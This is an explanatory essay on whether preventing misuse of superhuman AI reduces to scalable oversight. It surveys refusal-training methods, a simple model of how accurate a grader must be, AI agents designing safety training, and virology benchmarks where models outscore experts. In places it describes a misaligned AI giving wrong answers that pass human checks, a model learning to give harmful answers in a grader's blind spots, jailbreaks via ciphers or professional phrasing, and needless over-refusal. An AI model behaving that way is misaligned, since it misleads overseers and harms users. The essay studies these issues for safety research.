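# Is preventing the misuse of superhuman AI a special case of scalable oversight?

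## Misuse prevention, scalable oversight and the claim that joins them

Misuse prevention tries to stop people from deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes, for instance by asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Scalable oversight tries to supervise AI systems reliably when the supervisors cannot judge the systems' work well unaided. The two may be connected because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training requires someone to judge which answers are dangerous. If a model comes to know more than any human expert, nobody may be able to make that judgment. Preventing the misuse of superhuman AI would then be a special case of scalable oversight. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts in the relevant field, such as virology or cryptography, and not necessarily better at everything.

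### Misuse, misalignment and refusal training

In misuse, a person has the bad intent, whereas in misalignment the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving an answer that it knows is wrong but that will survive a human check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two this way because defenses against hostile people differ a good deal from defenses against hostile AI systems. David Krueger, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), objected to a similar scheme that treats "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options, which he thinks confuses discussion. The distinction between misuse and misalignment still matters to the claim that preventing misuse is a special case of scalable oversight, since a method built for hostile machines may not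 work against hostile people.

Refusal training is a standard safeguard against misuse, and it usually relies on some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare and rate different answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use this method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains that harmlessness differs from the other two aims because it requires the model to withhold dangerous output even when the user wants it and it is true. Raters should therefore score a refusal above a working recipe for a nerve agent, but a useful answer above a needless refusal. In variants such as Constitutional AI, a model rates the answers instead of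 a person. Either way, the original model learns from the ratings, including any mistakes about what is dangerous.

The grader's job can be hard in biology because much of the field is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the example of tools for creating new treatments, which can also be used to study dangerous toxins. It reports that developers have tended either to refuse a lot, which can get in the way of clinicians, students and researchers, or to refuse very little and trust the user. Neither policy requires much judgment, but a developer who wants something in between has to decide whether each answer gives serious help towards harm.

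Whether an answer gives "serious help" depends on how much it adds compared with other sources. Researchers call the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model "uplift", and a grader can't determine it just by reading the answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which some groups planned a biological attack with the internet alone and others also had a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how viable the plans were. Those results are old, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite evidence from 2025 that models had become more useful for such work. But the 2024 studies needed control groups to make the comparison, and graders don't have a control group for each answer.

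### Two senses of scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The designer might really want the robot to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. But a robot can do well on that signal without achieving the real goal, for example by hiding the mess under the rug.

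Amodei and colleagues framed this as learning from sparse rewards. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the designers evaluate it on all of them. The agent may learn which easily observed signals predict the real reward, or ask for feedback where it would be most informative. As a first experiment they suggested simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts. Throughout, the human judge is competent, in that a user who spends a few hours in the office can tell whether it is clean.

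By 2022 the term "scalable oversight" had come to cover a harder problem. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wanted supervision, in the form of "labels, reward signals, or critiques", that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when models have important knowledge that their supervisors lack or try to mislead them. They proposed to study the problem in advance through "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model and experts check the result afterwards. They cite the 2016 paper for the term, but that paper dealt with a shortage of supervisors' time, and more time does not help supervisors who would not recognize the right answer.

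Other papers draw a similar distinction. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) places it at the arrival of artificial general intelligence, after which scalable oversight is a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sorts problems with human feedback by whether anyone can expect to fix them. It classes mistakes caused by too little time, attention or care as tractable, and people's inability to evaluate hard tasks, even with perfect information and extended time, as fundamental. Papers still use the term "scalable oversight" differently. *AI Alignment* (2023) uses it for both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate, while *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) reserves it for tasks too complex for people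 to understand and verify directly.

The claim about misuse concerns the 2022 sense of scalable oversight. If cost were the only problem, a developer could hire more virologists. Cost may still become a problem first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. The paper is about code and experiments inside AI companies, but a public chatbot also has a volume problem, and a safeguard can fail because there are too few reviewers even when an expert could understand every case. Such a failure is not evidence for the claim about misuse.

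### The claim in three premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Refusal training needs labels that mark which answers give serious help towards harm.
2. Once a model's knowledge exceeds that of human experts, people cannot supply those labels reliably.
3. Supplying reliable labels where people cannot is what scalable oversight means.

The conclusion is that preventing the misuse of superhuman AI is a special case of scalable oversight.

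No published defense of the claim under this name seems to exist, but its parts are familiar. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) comes closest to putting them together. Under the heading of scalable oversight, the company worried that people's feedback might not be accurate or informed enough to train models out of harmful behavior across a wide range of circumstances. It added that an AI system might fool people into approving misleading advice, or that people might be able to judge correctly with enough effort but not at the necessary scale. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic later repeated the general concern in a statement to the US Senate.

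That passage supports the premises about labels and expertise but does not assert the conclusion. "Harmful behavior" there covers much more than helping a would-be poisoner, since the post also discusses bias, unreliability and dishonesty. Anthropic also sketched three scenarios in the post for how hard AI safety might be. In the most optimistic one, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment, and intentional misuse is among the main risks that remain. If misuse can remain a risk after alignment is solved, it is hard to see preventing it as a branch of the same problem.

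The best-known illustration of the premise about expertise also comes from Anthropic: a chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. The company used it to explain misalignment, and it only partly applies to misuse. A novice learns who won when the game ends, but waiting to see the result of a dangerous answer means waiting for someone to use it.

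How far off that situation is depends on the field. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that overseeing smarter systems is difficult because the overseer has no ground truth, meaning no independently checkable right answer to correct against. He thought this problem had not yet arrived, since people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts, and needed help from other models only because the transcripts were long. He was describing the general conduct of 2025 models. Judging whether a given passage of virology gives a terrorist real help is a narrower task, and his conclusion may not hold for it.

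Anthropic proposed having AI systems partly supervise themselves or assist human supervisors, so that a small amount of good human supervision has a large effect. The post counts Constitutional AI among the techniques for this. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both can be right, because Bodkin and colleagues mean more ambitious protocols, such as debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge. The claim describes common practice if AI feedback counts as scalable oversight, since companies already use it to train refusals, but only a hope if the term is limited to methods that demonstrably work beyond human expertise.

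### Where the objections fall

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises cover only refusal training. Misuse prevention also includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, watching for suspicious users and deciding who gets access. The argument must also assume that refusals determine whether misuse is prevented. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption, and about whether other safeguards make the labels unnecessary or easy to produce.

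Fixed hazard categories might keep the labels within human reach even when the model's knowledge is superhuman. An authority can list dangerous pathogens or topics in advance and tell graders to mark anything that touches them, and recognizing a listed item is far easier than estimating uplift. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about robots that learn by trial and error. They wrote that hard-coded avoidance, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, works well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They did not expect such rules to cover a system running a power grid, where the possible failures are too many to list. Hazard lists have the same weakness, because they cover what experts already fear, and a superhuman model might come up with something no expert has thought of.

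The need for labels depends partly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Below the threshold, the developer can use test results to argue that the model cannot give serious help, so it does not matter much what the model refuses. This inability argument is almost by definition unavailable for a model that is superhuman in the dangerous field itself, but it may hold for one that is superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at laboratory work. Somebody also has to set and grade the tests, which raises the question of expertise again.

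With access controls, a developer judges the person rather than the answer. A developer who gives the full model only to vetted users has to find out who they are and what they are working on, which institutions have long experience doing. This reduces the need for labels but does not remove it, because the version for everyone else still has to withhold something.

Generalization is another way around the labeling problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) names two leading candidates for training models on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is scalable oversight, which improves the training signal. The other is to train on easier tasks that people can supervise and rely on the model to generalize to the hard ones. The paper is about AI agents doing alignment research, but the same choice exists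 for refusals. A model that has learned from thousands of well-understood cases not to help with poisons might also decline to help with a poison unknown to science, even though nobody had labeled such an answer. But nobody can directly check whether the model has generalized this way, which is why Bowkis and colleagues regard predicting generalization as an open problem.

The difference between a hostile user and a hostile model bears on whether "supplying labels that people cannot supply" adequately describes scalable oversight. In Bowman and colleagues' account, the supervised model may itself be trying to mislead. In a pure case of misuse, the model is honest with its developer, and the adversary is a customer who disguises a request or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. An honest superhuman model could in principle grade its own answers, since it could identify the dangerous ones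 better than anyone else. The labeling problem would then be mild, though the model could still make mistakes. The problem becomes severe when nobody can tell whether the model is honest, and that difficulty comes from misalignment. This suggests that the hardest part of the claim may not be about misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that progress on alignment can make misuse worse, because a model that follows wishes more exactly also follows malicious wishes more exactly. They note that the developers of Constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The conflict between alignment and misuse prevention is avoidable in principle, since a system could be aligned to the interests of everybody who counts morally, but a system aligned to a small group can serve that group against everyone else. This complicates the claim that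 preventing misuse is a special case of scalable oversight, because a supervision method that works on superhuman models would also help a malicious person who controls such a model use it to do harm.

### Special case, partial dependence or shared tools

If preventing misuse were a special case of scalable oversight, anyone who had solved scalable oversight would also have solved misuse prevention. Stolen weights are a counterexample. Even if the developer had a perfect grader and a model with perfect refusals, a thief could remove the refusals, which according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung takes only a tiny amount of further training. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse, are another counterexample, because they can work even if the model was trained on correct labels. A defender of the claim therefore has to restrict it to safeguards whose success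 depends on somebody's judgment of how dangerous a piece of content is.

Misuse prevention is a special case of scalable oversight under one definition of the term, but that definition is too broad to be useful. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists arguments for and against scalable oversight research that it labels dubious, including the complaint that the term can simply mean getting superhuman AI to do what we want. Developers want their models not to assist murderers, so this definition would cover misuse prevention, along with nearly everything else in AI safety.

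A weaker relation is partial dependence, in which at least one part of misuse prevention needs reliable judgments that people cannot make unaided, while other parts do not. If the three premises are true, they support this weaker relation for refusal training. Refuting it would require showing that lists, thresholds, vetting or generalization can always replace these judgments.

The relation of shared tools is weaker still: the same methods help with both problems, but either could be solved without the other. Richard Ngo (2024) comes close to this view in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, where he proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because the technical work overlaps so much. Monitoring what an AI system does needs much the same infrastructure as monitoring what its users do. Stopping one AI system from sending another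 a hidden harmful message resembles stopping a human from jailbreaking it. These are good analogies, and developers can save effort by building such tools once. However, the analogies concern monitoring and robustness, and are little help in determining who can supply a correct label.

### Four questions

The claim is strongest for safeguards that need frequent judgments of danger which only a model can make and no person can check. The answers to four questions show how closely a given safeguard fits this description.

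1. What needs judging? It may be a single answer, a request, the person who sends it, the abilities of a whole model, or a new scientific result. Only some of these call for knowledge that a superhuman model has and people lack.
2. How often? A developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities a limited number of times and can assemble a panel of specialists to do it. A filter on a public chatbot has to decide on every message, and there the older problem of costly feedback comes in even when each decision is easy.
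3. Who can judge it? Sometimes a clerk with a checklist is enough, and sometimes the work takes a specialist with months to spare. The claim needs cases in which the specialist also fails.
4. Can anyone trust the best available judge? Human graders get tired, and some hand their work to chatbots, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes. AI graders bring other troubles. Bowkis and colleagues warn that models with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

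## AI feedback in refusal training, from Constitutional AI to safe-completions

In 2022 Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI to train a model to refuse harmful requests without any human labels of harm. Its models were then only approaching ordinary crowdworkers at recognizing harmful answers, but one of its stated reasons for the method was to help supervise more capable AI. This makes Constitutional AI the strongest historical support for the claim that preventing misuse is a kind of scalable oversight. OpenAI's later methods also used an AI grader but changed what it had to judge. In each method, the grader's judgment depends partly on a written rule and partly on its knowledge of the subject.

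### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful, so its answers to harmful requests were usually harmful. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out such answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. After each answer, they told the model to criticize the answer in light of a principle and then rewrite it. For example, when asked for help hacking a neighbor's wifi, the model first recommended an app. Its critique was that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal, and its revision advised against it.

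The researchers repeated this four times per prompt, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful, and skipping the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the model explaining the danger correctly.

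The second stage replaced human ratings of harmlessness with AI ratings. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate "feedback model" chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers as labels, so an uncertain choice counted for less than a confident one. They trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

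Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models each offered an answer, and picked the better one. They judged the models trained with AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback. The new models were also virtually never evasive, whereas the older ones often shut down sensitive conversations with a stock refusal. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation over an evasion when both were equally harmless, while the human labels used to train the older models came from a period when workers rewarded evasiveness. Too much training with AI feedback also had side effects, such as boilerplate assurances to users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

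The written principles left most of the judgment to the feedback model. They told it to choose the less harmful answer, or the one that sounded more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. None of the 32 principles in the two stages names a weapon, a pathogen or a chemical, so a grader has to rely on its own knowledge to recognize that an innocent-looking laboratory instruction is dangerous. But the prompts probably seldom required that kind of knowledge, since crowdworkers had written many of them to elicit harmful answers. One request that Bai and colleagues mention is "How do I make anthrax?", which a grader can recognize as dangerous without expertise in microbiology.

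### Why Anthropic replaced the human labels

Bai and colleagues gave four motives for developing Constitutional AI, and the first was to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. They wanted models to stay harmless even as some AI abilities reached or exceeded human level, and inferred that they would need techniques that do not rely on people to supervise everything. They wrote that AI supervision might work for such models if the supervisor's abilities grow in proportion to those of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with people's goals. The method's own developers therefore held a view close to the premise that experts will no longer be able to supply the labels. Their condition that the supervisor stay aligned also makes the solution depend on a trustworthy grader.

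The other three motives have nothing to do with superhuman knowledge, and would apply even if a human expert could judge every answer perfectly. The researchers wanted a model that explained its refusals. They wanted to state the aims of training in a short list, because nobody can summarize tens of thousands of human labels. They also wanted to change those aims without collecting new labels.

Their evidence that AI could do the grading also came from cases that people could judge. One test had 438 pairs of answers, for which the researchers had fixed the correct choices in advance. The largest model they tried had 52 billion parameters, and the trend suggested that larger ones would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Another test left out borderline cases by using 254 conversations that a crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both given the lowest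 or the highest possible score for harmfulness. These tests show that a model can reproduce people's judgments of harm cheaply and in large numbers, which is scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, but they couldn't show that a model's judgment is reliable where people's judgment fails.

### Rules that leave the grader less to decide

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) objected that a Constitutional AI principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" lets the grading model decide what counts as harmful. They wanted to enforce a detailed policy instead, one that sorted requests into categories and assigned each category a type of response: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people at risk of self-harm, or full compliance.

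They then broke each type of response down into propositions, which are simple statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a given answer. The reward was a weighted sum of these probabilities, added to the score from an ordinary helpfulness model:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

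Here φ₁ is the probability of the first proposition and w₁ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that answers that followed the policy would score higher than those that didn't.

In this system, the written rule largely determines how the model should respond. A request for malware counts as a request for criminal advice, which the model should refuse, so the grader only has to check whether the answer complies with the request, not whether the code would run. The requests still have to be sorted, and Mu and colleagues used an automatic labeler for this. Human labelers agreed with it on 85% of the requests it marked as fine to answer and 90% of those it marked for a firm refusal.

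Members of the research team who knew the policy well then compared the trained models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human labels produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the evaluation set, because too few examples showed annotators giving a low score to a needless refusal. Some annotators also favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. These mistakes came from incomplete instructions and unbalanced data, so more medical or technical expertise wouldn't have prevented them. Mu and colleagues' method needed only 518 human-labeled answers, to tune the grader's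 prompts, and was quick to update. But they tested it only where the desired behavior breaks down into explicit, easy-to-judge propositions, and it is not easy to judge whether a protocol would seriously help a competent poisoner.

A month after the final version of that paper, OpenAI taught the rules to the model itself. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that earlier methods used written policies only to produce labels, so the model had to work out the policy from examples. The new method uses no answers written or labelled by people. It starts with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. The developers insert the relevant policy into the prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answers, and then remove the policy from the prompt. They fine-tune the model on this data so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, they apply reinforcement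 learning with a reward model that can read the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The o1 model decodes the message, recognizes the trick, goes through the policy and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at avoiding harmful answers and at not refusing harmless requests. Greater ability clearly helped the model work out what the user was asking for, and the policy then determined how it should respond. A policy against facilitating wrongdoing would help less with a laboratory procedure whose danger the model and its grader had both failed to recognize.

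### Grading the answer instead of the request

A malicious user could get around rules about which requests to refuse by sounding professional. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about the electrical circuit for igniting a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question was phrased as an engineering problem, but refused when asked more bluntly for the same information.

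Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges what the model writes. One grader gives the answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it fully complies with the policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, but a refusal can still get substantial reward because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. The model can answer in full, give only general information, or decline and point the user elsewhere. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model has to decline even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

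OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match. The main test is now whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", rather than whether the user wants instructions for wrongdoing. The policy allows a general account of how car thieves work but not specific, usable instructions. Most people could apply that rule to car theft, but in biology the grader has to know which detail turns a textbook description into a workable procedure. The standard is close to uplift, and the rule doesn't specify which answers meet it. Safe-completion training therefore requires its grader to have more subject knowledge than rule-based rewards did, and supports the claim better.

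The evidence that safe-completion training works is good for ordinary misuse and weaker for biology. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, about equally safe on the rest, and more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was more helpful but no safer. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3 on these prompts, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model with different training data, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to its safety training.

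Model graders produced those scores. The model that graded severity did not see the policy and had to estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. As a check, three to five people, who also did not see the policy, reviewed the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, drawn at random from the same pool of ChatGPT prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, which is consistent with the model graders' scores. But OpenAI had chosen these reviewers for their record on knowledge work, not for expertise in biology. Their agreement with the model graders is reassuring for prompts about fraud and theft, but it is little evidence that either group could recognize a dangerous step in a virology protocol.

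OpenAI may train its newer models differently. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that moves beyond bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar position early. In its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Yuan and colleagues cite, the company said it preferred answers that were both within policy and more helpful. Anthropic has also used written rules to train separate misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, outlines Anthropic's more recent refusal training. Claude Opus 4.8 first went through supervised training that included alignment-relevant data, and most of its alignment training came later.

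### How good the grader has to be

A simple calculation shows how much a developer needs from the grader. Suppose that a model can either answer a request or refuse it. Answering earns h if the grader judges the answer benign and costs p if the grader judges it harmful. Refusing earns 0. If an answer really is harmful and the grader recognizes this with probability q, the average reward for giving it is

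(1 − q)h − qp

Training favors refusal when this is less than zero, which means when

q > h/(h + p)

With h = 1 and p = 4, the grader has to catch more than 20% of harmful answers. A grader that catches only three in ten (q = 0.3) would still teach the model to refuse, because answering would earn 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average.

A developer can lower the bar further by raising the penalty, but this may also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. If the grader wrongly flags answers to these harmless requests with probability f, the model keeps answering them only if f is below the bar. The developer therefore needs a bar between f and q. In theory, even a poor grader is enough if q is slightly higher than f. If q is 0.03 and f is 0.01, a penalty of 49 puts the bar at 0.02, and training pushes the model to refuse the dangerous requests and answer the harmless ones,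 although in practice noise would probably hide so small a difference. If q equals f, no penalty helps, and the model learns either to answer both kinds of request or to refuse both.

Mu and colleagues tested rule-based rewards with graders of four sizes, whose average accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Larger graders hardly changed how often the trained model gave unsafe answers, but they reduced needless refusals. With a small grader, the model mostly just learned to refuse, so it seems an inaccurate grader can keep a model safe by making it less useful.

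Under the safe-completion reward, no answer scores below zero and a refusal can earn something. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if the grader judges it safe and 0 otherwise, while a safe alternative earns u. A harmful answer then earns 1 − q on average, so training favors the alternative when q > 1 − u. With u = 0.5, the grader has to flag more than half of the harmful answers. The developer can't raise a penalty here, but can lower this threshold by increasing the reward for safe alternatives, and u = 0.8 brings it back to 0.2. The model will then also avoid a harmless answer if the grader flags it more than 20% of the time, so q still has to be higher than f.

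All of this treats q as a single number, but a grader may recognize some hazards well and miss others. Suppose that nine in ten harmful answers concern familiar hazards, and the grader catches 90% of these. The tenth concerns a hazard the grader doesn't know, and it flags such answers only 2% of the time, no more often than harmless ones. Overall, q is about 0.81, far above the bar of 0.2. If the model being trained can't tell the two groups apart, it will learn to refuse both. If it can, it will learn to give harmful answers about the unfamiliar hazard, because they earn 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.9 on average, exactly as much as harmless answers. A model that knows more than its grader is more likely to be able to tell the groups apart. If requests about the unfamiliar hazard never come up in training, the reward neither encourages nor discourages answering them, and the outcome depends on how the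 model generalizes from the hazards it has seen.

This refines the premise that people cannot supply reliable labels for superhuman models. A grader can make many errors and still be good enough, but not for hazards where its q is no higher than its f. AI graders may have fewer of these blind spots than people do, especially in fields like virology, where models outscore experts on some tests. But to measure q and f, a developer needs answers that somebody already knows to be harmful or harmless. Mu and colleagues could check their grader against labels they had written themselves. If nobody can write such labels, a developer might have an excellent grader but be unable to confirm it, which is a scalable oversight problem in the 2022 sense.

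A developer can also avoid the problem by refusing every prompt that is even remotely relevant to dangerous biology. The grader then only has to recognize the topic. Yuan and colleagues reject this option because it blocks too many legitimate requests, but some developers might accept that if the field is small enough.

### When AI agents design the training

By 2026 AI systems could design the training as well as grade it. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that automatically trained several faults out of models, including a weakness to some jailbreaks. In the larger August study by Chen and colleagues, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train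 the model for about half an hour on one processor and submit it for scoring. The agents could not use test questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model.

Compliance with jailbreaks is the fault most directly relevant to misuse. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three sets of harmful requests. One set was disguised with a string of text added at the end, one with a role-play, and one by rewording. The agents' best method closed 67% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best of seven ideas from human researchers closed about 10%, which the agents surpassed after 14.5 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The method also improved on the untrained model's performance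 on jailbreaks the agents had never seen, and it still worked on a larger model.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet worked on all ten faults at once, and the researchers rejected any solution that made Opus refuse harmless requests more often. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This is early evidence that a weaker model can do much of the alignment training of a stronger one.

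For misuse, however, the study measured only harms that people can already recognize. The researchers read about 25 examples from each benchmark and accepted it only if the labels were correct, a check they could not have made for a hazard beyond their understanding. They also ran automated audits, in which one model invents scenarios to test another, and their instructions for jailbreaks specified a request "whose aim is clearly harmful" in a new disguise. The unseen jailbreaks also tested whether the training carried over to new disguises. None of these tests was designed to test whether the model would withhold something dangerous that no person had recognized as dangerous.

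Chen and colleagues deliberately chose measurable faults and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. (Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) had applied language models to scalable oversight itself.) They argued that automation is comparatively safe here because each fix is tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human. That is true of each decision about a fix, but people had already decided what would count as harmful on the benchmark.

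They also accept that the approach cannot address a fault that has no benchmark, either because the fault is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to test. They propose training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a full test. The tool would save a lot of work, but somebody would first have to find the examples and recognize them as harmful.

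## Virology questions on which models outscore experts

AI models may already know more virology than the people who would have to grade them. On questions about practical laboratory work, the best models have outscored the typical expert since 2024, and by April 2026 two of them had outscored every expert tested. This could mean that people can no longer reliably label dangerous answers in the field, though the scores only measure skill at solving laboratory problems, which is a different task from recognizing that a solution is dangerous.

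### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety in 2025. The test covers troubleshooting experiments, because laboratory work depends on skills that people learn more from colleagues than from textbooks, such as interpreting an ambiguous image and deciding what to do next. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that misuse has been unlikely because this kind of knowledge is hard to acquire.

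SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test was made. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts edited the questions in a double-blind review, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next.

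SecureBio gave each virologist questions on the methods they said they knew best. The virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Later models did much better. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 shortly before its release, and the most recent score here comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

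| Test-taker | Tested | Score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | about 54% | all |

Models also outscore experts on questions closer to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on a companion test about pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying, again beating every expert who took it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on a test of niche biology that only a handful of specialists know. Some of the human scores are based on few answers, since experts often answer only part of a test. One specialist beat GPT-5.5 on the niche biology test but answered only two questions.

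The answer key for the virology test also came from virologists. According to SecureBio, each answer is the consensus of a few experts, so the low human scores mean that individual virologists often miss the answer their colleagues agree on. SecureBio suggests that models do better because their training data contains the knowledge of the whole field. The scores are therefore evidence against using a single virologist as a grader, but not against using a panel with time to confer.

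Even panels may be reaching the limit of what they can label correctly. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". If the models are right in those cases, the panel's labels are wrong, and asking more virologists may not correct them.

### A prediction that only an experiment can check

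In June 2026 Anthropic reported testing its models on a biology task whose answers came from experiments instead of expert consensus. The models had to predict how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus that can deliver gene therapies. The company Dyno Therapeutics had developed a set of modified candidates but had not published their properties. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, the tier above its Opus models, outperformed specialized protein models by reasoning about the biology, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task.

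The comparison was with other software, so it doesn't show that the models beat human experts. Shell assembly is also the simplest viral trait to predict in this context, according to Anthropic. Anthropic still treated the result as a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and cited it when explaining why a less capable model would handle most biology questions sent to Claude Fable 5.

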